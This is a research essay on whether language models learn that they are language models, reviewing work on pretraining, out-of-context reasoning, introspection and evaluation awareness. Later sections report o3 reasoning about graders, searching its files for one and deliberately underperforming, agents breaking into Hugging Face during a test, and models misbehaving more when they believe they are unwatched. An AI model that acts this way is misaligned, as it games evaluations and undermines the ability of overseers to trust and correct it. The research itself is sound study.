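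Pretraining data contains enough text about AI for a model to learn from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) searched their pretraining data for discussion of AI and for sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, and their filter flagged 9.3% of it. They then trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on different mixtures of data and gave each version scenarios in which an AI could behave as its developers would want or misbehave, for example by avoiding being shut down. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the base model trained on unfiltered text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Removing the flagged documents reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions for which the researchers had written no such documents.

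The experiment shows that text about AI strongly affects what a model predicts about AI. It doesn't show that the model applies the text to itself, because the prompt assigned it the role of an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues say that their questions measure how a model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave. If the prompt had told the same model that it was a Victorian butler, it would presumably have used what it had read about butlers. Training on papers, news stories and manuals therefore rewards knowledge of language models, but a model can have that knowledge without knowing that it is a language model.

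### Text by language models

Transcripts look more promising because a language model uses "I" in them, but they come from other models or, at best, from the new model's predecessors, since the corpus was complete before the new model existed. A model that took every "I" as referring to itself would also predict badly, because in a large corpus the word refers to a nurse in one document, Jane Eyre in another and ChatGPT in a third. A corpus may also contain conversations in which people test how much models know about themselves, and Berglund and colleagues expect these to teach a model the subtle signs that distinguish one kind of writer from another.

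Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4, according to the model's system card (2025), which describes the tests done before release. In an earlier experiment, researchers told a Claude model a made-up story in which Anthropic was training it together with a chicken producer called Jones Foods and wanted it to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. About 150,000 transcripts from this experiment ended up in Claude Opus 4's pretraining data, without the instructions that set out the story. An early version of the model then sometimes filled in the missing instructions. When someone asked "How are you?" and started the model's answer with the experiment's distinctive marker, the model wrote itself a reminder to prioritise the interests of Jones Foods, then gave a friendly reply.

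This resembles self-knowledge because the model was applying claims about a Claude model to what it was doing, but those claims were false. To predict the transcripts well, a model has to infer what the speaker believes about its own situation, and the loss is equally low whether or not those beliefs are true. Pretraining may not be the only cause, since Anthropic thinks the transcripts' resemblance to the format it uses later in training contributed.

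Finished assistants make similar mistakes. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists cases in which a model gave the wrong name for itself. Google's Gemini-Pro, for example, claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), a version of GPT-4o answered correctly in its web interface but gave confused answers when the researchers used the programming interface and asked which version of Claude it was. These models had learned that they were language models, but not reliably which one. The errors could come from fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so these cases are only suggestive.

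Berglund and colleagues offer a better argument about text by similar models. A model needs to know about a stranger's life and state of mind to predict what they will write, but it may be able to predict what a similar model wrote by consulting its own tendencies, which is a kind of introspection. Such text is increasingly common. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of a sample of English web pages from July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT appeared. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so false positives account for little of this. Developers also add such text on purpose. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes how they use a great deal of computing power to have models rephrase web pages for pretraining.

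Most text written by language models doesn't discuss its author, so a model learns a style from it rather than facts about language models. The introspective shortcut could still lower the loss, and it is the first suggestion that involves the model's own workings. But the shortcut could be just a routine that uses the model's own habits to make predictions whenever a text looks like a language model wrote it. This works because the model that wrote the text resembles the model predicting it, and it works equally well whether or not the predicting model represents that resemblance.

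### Would leaving the fact out be more complicated?

A model might also gain self-knowledge as a side effect of learning a better picture of the world, which improves prediction. In the same appendix, Berglund and colleagues suggest that as this picture becomes more accurate and coherent, it may at some point be simpler for it to include the fact that the model is a language model. They compare this to scientists' belief in regions of the universe so distant that their light will never reach us. Scientists believe these regions exist because a theory that made an exception for them would be more complicated.

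They say, for example, that the reader being a language model would explain why nearly all the documents come from websites, mostly American ones of the 2020s, when people have used language in many other places and times. But somebody having collected the documents to train a language model would explain this equally well, and any outsider who found the corpus could work that out.

The comparison with physics has the same gap. A theory that covers the whole universe implies that distant regions exist, so denying that they exist takes an extra clause. A good theory of the AI industry likewise implies that some model is learning from this corpus. But it doesn't imply "and I am that model", which is the kind of knowledge Lewis's two gods lacked. A world model can leave out that belief without adding an exception, so it needn't be any more complicated.

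The capacity needed to store the belief is probably tiny too. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a different question, how many parameters it takes to give a model a goal that its world model already describes. If the world model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, then 50 bits are enough to single out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion, though he warns that the details would be tricky. If marking the concept "language model" as "what I am" takes a similar number, even a small benefit would outweigh the capacity used. But the model would also lose little by leaving the mark out, so simplicity alone is only a weak reason to expect either outcome.

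The simplicity argument is stronger if a model can use the same machinery to set its own confidence and to predict language models' mistakes. Suppose a base model can't multiply seven-digit numbers. When a textbook gives such a product, training will teach the model to spread its probability over many possible digits, because that is the best it can do. Suppose it also has to predict transcripts in which language models get long products wrong. If the same machinery handled both tasks, what the model learned about language models would directly change its confidence in its own predictions, which is close to self-location. Gradient descent might not merge the two, but this seems the most plausible way for ordinary pretraining to give a model a concept of itself.

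### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate how large these effects might be. Only the corpus size, 15 trillion tokens, is real. It comes from the public dataset described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024).

Suppose that 0.4% of the tokens, or 60 billion, come from language models' replies in transcripts. A model that ignores who is speaking has a loss of 2.00 bits per token on these replies and 2.70 on everything else.

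Recognising that the speaker is an AI assistant improves the prediction of a few tokens. After "As an", the next word is "AI" perhaps 1% of the time on an average web page and perhaps 50% of the time in an assistant's reply. A predictor that has recognised the assistant saves log₂(0.50/0.01) ≈ 5.6 bits when "AI" comes next. If it saves this much on one token in 56 and nothing on the rest, the average saving on the replies is 0.1 bits per token. Knowing which company's assistant is speaking might save another 0.02 bits per token, mostly on names and characteristic phrases.

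| What the predictor takes into account | Loss on the replies (bits) | Average loss over the corpus (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the speaker | 2.00 | 2.69720 |
| The speaker is a language model | 1.90 | 2.69680 |
| Which language model it is | 1.88 | 2.69672 |
| Which language model it is, and "I am a language model too" | 1.88 | 2.69672 |

Recognising that a language model is speaking lowers the average loss by 0.0004 bits, or about 0.015%, which is too little to notice on a graph of the training run. The model can still learn to do it, because it helps on 60 billion tokens of the training text, and models learn facts that come up far less often. The total saving over the corpus is 6 billion bits. Cotra's loss gradient therefore exists, at least towards knowing what language models are and when one is speaking.

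The last row is the same as the one above it because the example assumes, with Ricón, that the extra belief changes no prediction, so the table illustrates his claim but isn't evidence for it. To represent introspection instead, suppose that a tenth of the replies come from a close predecessor, and that the model saves another 0.03 bits per token on them by consulting its own tendencies. The average loss then falls by a further 0.000012 bits, which adds up to 180 million bits over the corpus. That is far more than Carlsmith's 50 bits, but it wouldn't necessarily reward the belief "I am one of these", because a model can get the whole saving by consulting its tendencies as a routine, without holding the belief. Two models could therefore have the same loss on every text in the corpus while only one of them knew what it was. Telling them apart would require a task that the corpus doesn't contain.

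## What did GPT-3 and later models trained on text prediction alone know about themselves?

In 2022, Cotra and Ricón agreed that GPT-3 knew almost nothing about itself. Cotra's evidence in *Without specific countermeasures* was that GPT-3 couldn't use what it knew about language models to consistently predict text about its own design. Ricón replied on Nintil that such knowledge is of limited use and that GPT-3 seemed to have no self-concept.

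Cotra put GPT-3 near the bottom of a scale and expected more capable models to rank higher, while Ricón thought that models trained on text would stay near the bottom however large they became. GPT-3 alone can't settle this disagreement because it was a weak model.

### What GPT-3 could not have read

Cotra's standard is sensible because it tests whether a model can use a fact, not just recite it. But text about GPT-3's design is a poor test case for the original GPT-3. OpenAI had to finish the training corpus before training the model, and it wrote the GPT-3 paper to report how the trained model performed. The corpus therefore can't have included that paper or any of the articles that followed it. At best, it could have included text about GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2.

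Even if GPT-3 had known that it was OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, it would have had trouble predicting the sentence "GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters", because the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and nothing in the corpus gave the new number. Similarly, a woman can know who she is without knowing her blood type. GPT-3's failure is therefore evidence of missing facts at least as much as of missing self-awareness.

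GPT-3's successes are just as hard to interpret. Cotra says GPT-3 would call itself a language model from OpenAI "given certain prompts", but a prompt can tell the model what role to play as well as ask the question. Ricón makes this point about Gopher, a DeepMind model larger than GPT-3. Someone had given Gopher a prompt in which the speaker introduces itself as a large language model that predicts the next word. Ricón thought that whatever followed was role-play, however elaborate the prompt. By mid-2022 OpenAI also offered versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and what those versions said about themselves is not evidence about text prediction alone.

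A fairer test would have compared GPT-3's loss on a description of itself with its loss on a description of another company's model from the same year, since GPT-3 couldn't have read about either one. Testers would also have needed to run a second model of similar ability on both texts, in case one was easier to predict. Suppose the second model had a loss of 3.1 per token on both, while GPT-3 had 3.1 on the text about the other company's model and 2.9 on the text about itself. GPT-3 would then have had some information about itself that didn't come from reading. Equal losses would have shown only that GPT-3 couldn't inspect its own design, which is also true of most people.

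This comparison tests for introspection. To find out whether GPT-3 applied what it read to itself, someone would have had to put the facts into its training text first, as in the privacy-request test described earlier. Ricón's own questions wouldn't have shown this, because anyone who has read a machine-learning textbook can answer "What is your loss function?", and "What are you?" invites role-play. He also mentions researcher Quintin Pope's proposal to give a model an extra output that training never uses and ask the model what value will appear there. No text could contain the answer, but the model would have to know its own weights and multiply them to work it out, so it could easily fail this test and still know that it was a model.

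In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues made an early attempt to measure systematically what models know about themselves, asking about their architecture, training and similar matters. Ngo and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. They later put the questions to a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which answered 85% correctly without seeing any examples. But OpenAI had already fine-tuned this chat model, so the score doesn't show what text prediction alone had taught it. Correct answers also don't necessarily show that a model knows the facts apply to itself, because a person who has read about how companies usually build language models could answer many of the questions.

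### Teaching a model about a chatbot

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues got around the problem of missing facts by inventing seven chatbots, each with a name and a single habit. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's telephone code, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of these chatbots, without any examples of their answers, and then tested whether the models could answer as the chatbots would. For example, a prompt might name Pangolin and ask in English about the weather without mentioning German, and the model passed if it answered in German.

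This is called out-of-context reasoning, because the fact the model needs is in its training text and not in the prompt. The model also had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Although the extra training was fine-tuning, it consisted mainly of predicting descriptive text, so the results bear on what a model could learn about itself in pretraining. Adding general web text, up to 80% of the total, lowered the scores only modestly.

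The researchers first trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 identical copies of each description and then asked it 100 questions per chatbot. It got at most 6% right, compared with 2% before the extra training, and they attribute the difference to noise in the grading. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and the score rose to 17%.

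Berglund and colleagues don't settle why paraphrases help, but a related failure suggests an explanation. After training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", a model may be unable to say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Owain Evans, who managed the chatbot project, uses this example in his slides, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, and calls the problem the Reversal Curse. Training on a sentence makes each word more likely after the words before it, but doesn't enable the model to recall the fact from a different starting point. So a model trained on 300 copies of one sentence mostly learns to finish that sentence. If it has to predict 300 different sentences about Pangolin, storing the fact in a more general form will help with all of them.

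This makes GPT-3's ignorance of its own design even less surprising. If its corpus had somehow contained one or two descriptions of GPT-3, the model probably still couldn't have used them.

Larger models did better. In one version of the experiment, the researchers added 50 sample answers from each of three other chatbots, so that the models could learn that a chatbot's description predicts its answers. With one wording of the test prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 37%, and three smaller versions scored 29%, 14% and 10%. Results varied widely by task. The largest model always produced Quokka's stock phrase and gave the right telephone code about 60% of the time, but with this prompt it never answered in German. Most of the smallest model's points came from the stock phrase, which only requires linking a name to a string of words.

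Larger models also did better on a second set of tasks, so the trend doesn't depend on that phrase. Part of the trend reflects general ability, though, because small models also did worse when the description was in the prompt. Even the smallest models could learn to recall what a chatbot was supposed to do, but they were much worse at doing it.

A harder version of the test is closer to what a model would have to do to act on text about itself. Some documents said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt mentioned only Latent's AI, so the model had to combine the two facts. A version of Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion weights had the best average score, 9%. With one prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, and the researchers see no way to explain this without out-of-context reasoning. Most scores on the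 other tasks were close to zero.

Real text about AI is also full of contradictions, and a model that accepted all of it would learn many false things about itself. Berglund and colleagues tested how a model handles this, using conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, further documents showed which source was right. When TechNews had been right 75% of the time, GPT-3's answers matched its descriptions in 92% of cases about the remaining 20. The test only required GPT-3 to recall a description, not act on it.

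The last experiment added reinforcement learning. A small LLaMA model was asked in English to write one-sentence film reviews as Pangolin. It got up to one point for a positive review and ten more for writing in German. A model trained on documents about Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its average reward reached 9.16. A second model, trained without those documents, never learned to write in German, and its average reward stayed below 1. Reinforcement learning made the German answers common, but the first model would not have tried German if it had not learned from text that Pangolin answers in German.

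A model can pass this test without a sense of self. Pangolin is not GPT-3, and the prompts ask how Pangolin would answer, so the model can pass by imitating a character it has read about. It has to imitate seven such characters, and it can't be all of them. Berglund and colleagues accept this objection. They say they tested an ability that situational awareness plausibly requires, and that even a score near 100% wouldn't show that a model had a dangerous form of situational awareness.

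That is a fair answer, but the experiments then leave out the step that Cotra and Ricón disagree about. Lingens, lost in the library, had to combine what several books said and realise that he was the man in the biography. GPT-3 could combine information from different texts a little, but nobody had tested whether it could recognise that a text was about itself.

### What the GPT-4 base model wrote

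A more capable base model, the original GPT-4 before fine-tuning, surprised the people who tested it. Companies don't normally release the base models behind their best systems, but OpenAI had given some research groups access to this one. In an interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans says that he and his colleagues asked the model, without mentioning AI, to describe itself and its situation in as much detail as possible. He expected it to answer as a human, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did, perhaps claiming to be Bob, a programmer in Chicago.

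Instead, 15 of its 20 answers discussed AI. In some, the speaker claimed to be an AI or a neural network. In others, the speaker seemed human but wrote a lot about AI, or the answer turned into the kind of code used for language models. Evans calls the answers incoherent and strange, but he is confident that AI came up far more often than it would by chance. Twenty answers are a small sample, so the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten.

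Evans doesn't think the model had any deep knowledge of what it was. He thinks it more likely that the model was predicting text as usual and that the questions resembled those people ask an AI. The longer version of the prompt asked how the addressee's situation had come about and whether there had been different stages, which is an odd thing to ask a person. Evans is puzzled, though, because the training data ended in 2021, when conversations between people and AI systems were still rare. The corpus may have contained little more than science fiction and discussions of the Turing test, although only OpenAI knows what was in it.

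A model could often write about AI when asked this particular question, even if conversations with AIs are rare in the corpus, because it only has to predict who is likely to be asked it. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 in the corpus involved an AI, but that people were 3,000 times as likely to ask an AI about the stages of its origin as to ask a person. The odds that such a question is addressed to an AI would then be about 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Both starting numbers are invented, but they show how a good predictor could write about AI in 15 answers out of 20 without any belief about itself.

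Evans still finds the result interesting because the model connected faint clues with a very small part of its training text. He thinks this skill could contribute to situational awareness. In the earlier payroll account example, the system uses the same skill to work out what kind of text it is looking at.

The result also shows why it is hard to question a base model about itself. Whatever the prompt, the model continues a document, and any "I" in that document refers to its supposed author. If the question had appeared on a form for new students, the best prediction would have been a student's answer. This would be true even if the model firmly believed it was a language model, because that belief wouldn't change what students write on forms. So when a base model claims to be Bob or a neural network, the claim doesn't show whether it knows what it is.

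### Can a base model recognise its own writing?

Researchers can avoid questions about identity by asking a model whether it wrote a given text. In principle, a model could answer from its own tendencies without having read anything about itself. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, compared a Meta base model with 8 billion weights with the chat model Meta made from it. Each model wrote summaries, answers or continuations for about 1,000 texts from each of four collections. It was then shown either its own text or a human's and asked whether it was the author.

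The researchers counted how often a model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human-written text. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the model had written | Chat version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| Short summaries of news articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers and summaries based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
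| Continuations of laws, Reddit posts and other texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The base version did no better than guessing. The chat version did better on three of the four collections, although its 52.3% could easily be luck. Ackerman and Panickssery think that during fine-tuning and the further training that followed, the chat version learned what its own writing was like. In pretraining, a model's input is always the true text, never its own output.

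Nobody had trained the base version to answer questions, so it might have failed partly because it didn't understand this one, but a side-by-side test suggests there was another reason too. When it had to choose which of two texts it had written, it used their length. Its own texts were longer, but it treated greater length as a sign that somebody else had written a text, and it did worse on two of the collections as a result. It was apparently looking for a difference between the texts and guessing what the difference meant. The chat version also used length, and usually guessed correctly.

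Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model's own predictions, would have been a better clue to who wrote it. The chat version's own texts had much lower perplexity for it than human ones in all four collections, and it would mostly have answered more accurately by using perplexity alone. But its answers were only weakly related to perplexity, and so were the base version's. This matters for the suggestion that a model might learn what it is from its own tendencies. The probabilities that the model computed contained information about who had written the text, but the model made little use of it when asked.

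Even the chat version may not have recognised its own writing in particular, only the way AI assistants write in general. Once the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, it largely lost the ability to tell its writing from that of other companies' chat models.

Ackerman and Panickssery also found an activity pattern in the chat version that accompanied correct judgments about authorship. When they artificially strengthened this pattern, the model claimed to have written almost any text, and when they reversed it, the model denied having written its own. So something inside the chat version controls its claims of authorship, but an experiment on that version can't show whether pretraining had already created the pattern.

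### Models that have read little about AI

If base models write about themselves as AI only because their training data contains text about AI, removing that text should stop them. The closest case is a model that Tice and colleagues trained on data with most discussion of AI removed. It chose to misbehave less often than the unfiltered model, including on a second set of questions drawn from textbooks, where its rate of misbehavior was 22%, compared with 40% for the unfiltered model.

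But the prompts assigned the model the role of an AI assistant, and the filter deliberately left basic knowledge about AI in place. The experiment shows that a base model can play an AI after reading little about how AIs behave, presumably by relying on what it has read about people, companies and machines. It doesn't show whether the model would have mentioned AI unprompted.

This would be easy to test by giving both models the open question that Evans used. If he is right that the GPT-4 base model was just predicting a familiar kind of conversation, the filtered model should mostly answer as a human. If it still described itself as a program that predicts text, that would be much harder to explain as imitation, especially if the filter had been stricter. Evans lists "I'm GPT-6 being trained by OpenAI" among the facts that a model with strong enough out-of-context reasoning might guess even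 though people had kept them out of its training text.

Training a model on a corpus that ended in 1913 would be a stricter test still. The corpus would describe calculating machines, clockwork automata and spirit mediums, but no computers. The model couldn't call itself a language model, because it would have neither the term nor the idea. If it described itself as a clerk in Leeds, that would reveal little, since that description might just be the most likely continuation of the text. Testers could instead add a few hundred varied documents to the corpus, in the English of the time, about a machine that continues any text it receives and has some peculiar weaknesses. They could then check whether the model's predictions changed in texts that didn't mention the machine. If the model had only learned about one more invention, those predictions shouldn't change.

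### What prediction alone seems to provide

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues judged that base models at GPT-3's level had at best weak situational awareness. They thought these models couldn't recognise which stage of development they were in and didn't treat what they knew about language models as knowledge about themselves. Two later results fit this judgment, since neither shows a base model applying a fact about language models to itself. The GPT-4 base model could tell from slight clues that a text probably involved an AI, which takes world knowledge and skill at inference. The Llama base model couldn't pick out its own writing, even though the probabilities it assigned to the text might have helped.

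The evidence so far supports Ricón's expectation that pretraining alone would not produce situational awareness. The support is much weaker for his stronger claim that size makes no difference. The original GPT-4 dates from early 2023, and the models in the other two experiments had only 8 billion and 6.9 billion weights. In the chatbot experiments, the ability to act on facts from training text clearly improved with size. Most of the tests could also miss existing self-knowledge, because a base model has few occasions to show it.

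Asking newer base models what they are won't help much. Their training data contains far more conversations with AI assistants than GPT-4's did, so they will call themselves AI more readily for the ordinary reason Evans gives.

Cotra's scenario doesn't depend on pretraining alone, however, because Alex later learns from human ratings and other rewards. The film-review experiment is a small example of how the stages can combine. The model had learned about Pangolin from text, and reinforcement learning then got it into the habit of acting on that knowledge by writing in German.

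## What do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add?

After pretraining, a model knows a lot about language models but has little reason to apply this knowledge to itself, and later training could give it reasons to. Cotra made this case in May 2023, when Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, read her Ricón's objection. She agreed that a system could do science and engineering without a self-concept if its developers carefully kept it from understanding certain things about its training. But she thought "the path of least resistance" led to a system with a self-concept, because developers want their models to know what they are and make an effort to tell them.

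In his follow-up on Nintil, Ricón wrote that training on human feedback was more likely than text prediction to produce situational awareness, though still not very likely.

### Telling the model what it is

The easiest way to give a model facts about itself is to put them in its prompt. Most assistants receive a text from their developer before the user's first message. Cotra's example, the text for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, gave the chatbot's name, maker and job. Such facts make an assistant more useful. One that knows its training data end in 2021, for instance, can warn a user who asks about 2022. But the model has these facts only while they are in its prompt, and Cotra guessed that the awareness they produced in 2023 was shallow and brittle. Fine-tuning on many conversations in which the assistant describes itself correctly could make that awareness last.

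Ricón could reply that this only teaches the model more sentences to recite. Cotra's answer is that the wider the range of sums a model has to get right, the more likely it is to develop a real concept of arithmetic instead of memorising answers. She argued that the same goes for questions about the model itself.

Suppose an assistant has 20 features that matter to users, such as the date its training data ends and whether it can open a web page, and that users make 5,000 kinds of request. A model that memorised the right behaviour for every combination would need 100,000 entries. A model that stored each feature and each kind of request once would need 5,020, plus a rule for combining them. If fine-tuning covered only a tenth of the combinations, the first model would fail on most of the rest, while the second would get most of them right.

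Ricón wrote that Cotra's claim did not strike him as true. OpenAI had already taught GPT-4 that it was a language model, who had made it and which tools it could use, and he didn't think this had achieved much. He doesn't say why wider coverage would fail to help, and on this point Cotra has the better argument. But her argument doesn't resolve one of his doubts, because the rule that the second model learns might describe a character called "the assistant" rather than the model itself. Similarly, a crime writer can apply 20 facts about her detective consistently through a long series of novels.

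*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) introduces the Situational Awareness Dataset, which is meant to measure how situationally aware models are. Evans, who worked on it, says in *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that it has about 17 tasks and 12,000 questions, and that the team ran it on 19 models. Some questions ask for facts, such as when the model's developer released it. Other tasks require the model to use what it knows. In one, the prompt gives different instructions to humans and AIs, perhaps to answer in English or in German, and the model has to follow the one that applies to it. Evans says that many models found this surprisingly difficult. In another, the model has to pick two random words and produce the first as its next word with a probability of, say, 70% and the second with 30%. Ordinary conversation never calls for this, and to do it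 the model must take the textbook fact that language models produce probabilities and apply it to its own next word.

Laine and colleagues found that base models did much worse on their situational awareness test than models with further training, and that scores went up when the prompt contained basic facts about the model. Chat models beat their own base versions on this test but not on tests of general knowledge, so the extra training had added something more specific than general ability. Part of the gap may only reflect how hard it is to question a base model about itself. Even the best model of the time, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks.

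Claude 3 Opus did better when it had to describe its situation at length. In some answers, it correctly guessed that it might be taking part in research on self-awareness in language models, though the prompt hadn't mentioned such research. Evans saw this often enough to rule out luck, and he credited Anthropic's later training.

### Rewarding a model for being right about itself

Reinforcement learning can go further than supplying facts, because the reward can depend on whether a model's statements about itself turn out to be true. Suppose that a model states a probability *c* that it will solve a problem and then tries to solve it. Its reward for the statement is 1 − (*c* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If it solves a share *p* of such problems, its average reward is

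1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

The last term disappears when *c* equals *p*, so the model scores highest on average when it reports its own success rate. If it solves 30% of long multiplications and similar models solve 60%, it will average 0.79 by answering "30%" and 0.70 by answering "60%". People who rate answers apply a rough version of this rule when they mark an assistant down for promising something it then can't do.

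This undermines Ricón's heuristic that a model ignores whatever stays constant in training. In pretraining, the correct next token is the same whichever model is being trained, but with this reward the correct answer depends on the model and changes as the model improves. A writer can decide what her detective can do, but the assistant's claims about its abilities have to match the performance of the model that produces them. Ricón's Stratego example still has some force, because a model might earn this reward by detecting its own uncertainty without representing what kind of system it is. The reward favours introspection, which is only part of situational awareness.

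Two experiments from 2025 tested whether a model could describe tendencies it had learned from examples that never named them. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money in which the example answers always took the riskier option but never described this as taking risks. When asked afterwards to describe its attitude, the model chose words such as "bold" and rated itself as more willing to take risks. Another version, trained to write code with security holes, said that its code was insecure.

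The models can't be reciting these answers, because the training examples contained no such descriptions. A sceptic could reasonably explain the money experiment by saying that fine-tuning had turned the assistant into a reckless character, and that reckless characters describe themselves as bold. This explanation fits the code experiment less well, since careless programmers in fiction or on forums rarely say that their code is unsafe.

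Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept inside a Claude model, added it during an unrelated task, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the thought about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one in control trials, where he added nothing. Versions that had only been pretrained reported injected thoughts so often in control trials that they showed no net ability to detect them.

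A success rate of one in five is low, and Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable. The result still matters for the dispute because the answer was in neither the training data nor the prompt. Ricón had proposed a similar test, which was to question a model about its neurons. The comparison with the pretrained versions also suggests that later training contributes to introspection, although it might only teach a model when to stay silent.

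### Rewarding attention to the scoring

Neither of these routes addresses the claim in Cotra's story that troubled Ricón most, that Alex would come to understand its own reward as a thing in the world. Her argument for that claim depends on flaws in the reward. On the podcast, Wiblin objected that "behave well if somebody is watching" is a more complicated rule than "behave well", so training should favour the simpler one when both earn the same reward. Cotra answered that they often don't. Her example was a model that writes code on a limited budget for experiments. If it secretly overspends, it can run better experiments and deliver better code, and a developer who doesn't notice the overspending will reward it.

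Training can reward a model for predicting how its work will be scored, even when it does the task honestly. For example, a programming task may not specify what a function should do with an empty list, while a hidden test checks for one behaviour. A model that tries to predict what the test checks will pass slightly more often than one that doesn't.

Reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of thought common even if it helps only slightly. Suppose that 2% of a model's attempts include some thought about scoring, and that because these attempts do slightly better, each round of training raises the odds of such thoughts by 1%. After 256 rounds, about 21% of attempts will include them. The 1% is invented, but the 2% and 21% are close to what researchers have measured in a real model.

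That model was OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that o3 sometimes remarked in these chains that it was probably in a test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya trace where the remarks came from. They examined a stretch of reinforcement learning meant only to make the model more capable, before any safety training. On tests of whether the model would behave well, the share of answers in which it said that somebody was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, though the training had included no tasks of this kind. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not just started using the phrase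 everywhere.

The post is mainly about a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about scoring or oversight that exists outside the task's own story. Metagaming became more common on both kinds of test, even where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer chains of thought don't explain the increase. The model considered more and more hypotheses about what might earn reward, and it sometimes searched its working files for a grader it assumed was there. Later training runs at OpenAI showed the same trend.

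Schoen and Nitishinskaya also varied the consequences of the model's score. In one version, they told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its release. In the other, only scoring below the threshold would prevent its release. During training, the model reasoned more about being evaluated in the first version but not in the second, although it was given the same information about the evaluation in both. The model seems to have raised the subject when it was relevant to deciding how well to perform, which is closer to using the information than to repeating it.

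Reinforcement learning may not have taught o3 what a grader is. The model could have learned that in pretraining, and reinforcement learning could then have trained it to use that knowledge habitually, as in the film-review experiment. That would be enough for Cotra's argument, and the result counts against Ricón's claim that the training "doesn't push the model towards that at all".

Later safety training had mixed effects. On a test that pressed the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7%, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On the test with the threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberately poor performance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the improvement on the first test is hard to interpret. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing such thoughts down.

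In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents showed similar reasoning on a much larger scale when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, helped investigate the agents' conduct for a short independent report published in August 2026 with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. She says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* episode (2026) that many of the agents had impossible tasks and worked hard to find out how the test would score them, and that some accepted a lower chance of success in their own run so that the others could learn more.

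The agents also had an important false belief. They had read a published description of the test and expected a check on their work that OpenAI's version didn't contain. This belief was about what would happen to their own answers, and they had reached it by applying a general text to their own case. Lingens had to make the same kind of inference in the library, though the agents' case was fairly easy because they knew which test they were taking.

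### Telling a test from real use

Situational awareness also requires a model to know which stage it is in, such as testing or deployment. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured part of this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. A model's score was the chance that it gave a random test sample a higher probability than a random sample from real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on transcripts of conversations.

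The questions in the experiment are about texts, so a model could score highly using world knowledge alone, as in the example of the safety researcher and the printouts. Evidence of self-knowledge has to show that the model's judgment affects what it does next.

Apollo Research has some evidence of this kind, described in a talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The researchers took chains of thought in which a model had noticed that it was being tested, deleted those remarks and let the model continue. It then secretly did forbidden things more often. When they inserted such remarks into chains of thought that had none, it did so less often. Neither effect was complete, which the speaker suggests may be because the model weighs several considerations at once, or because deleting the visible words leaves some of the underlying state in place. Because the researchers changed only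 the remarks, the experiment is better evidence than any count of how often a model mentions tests.

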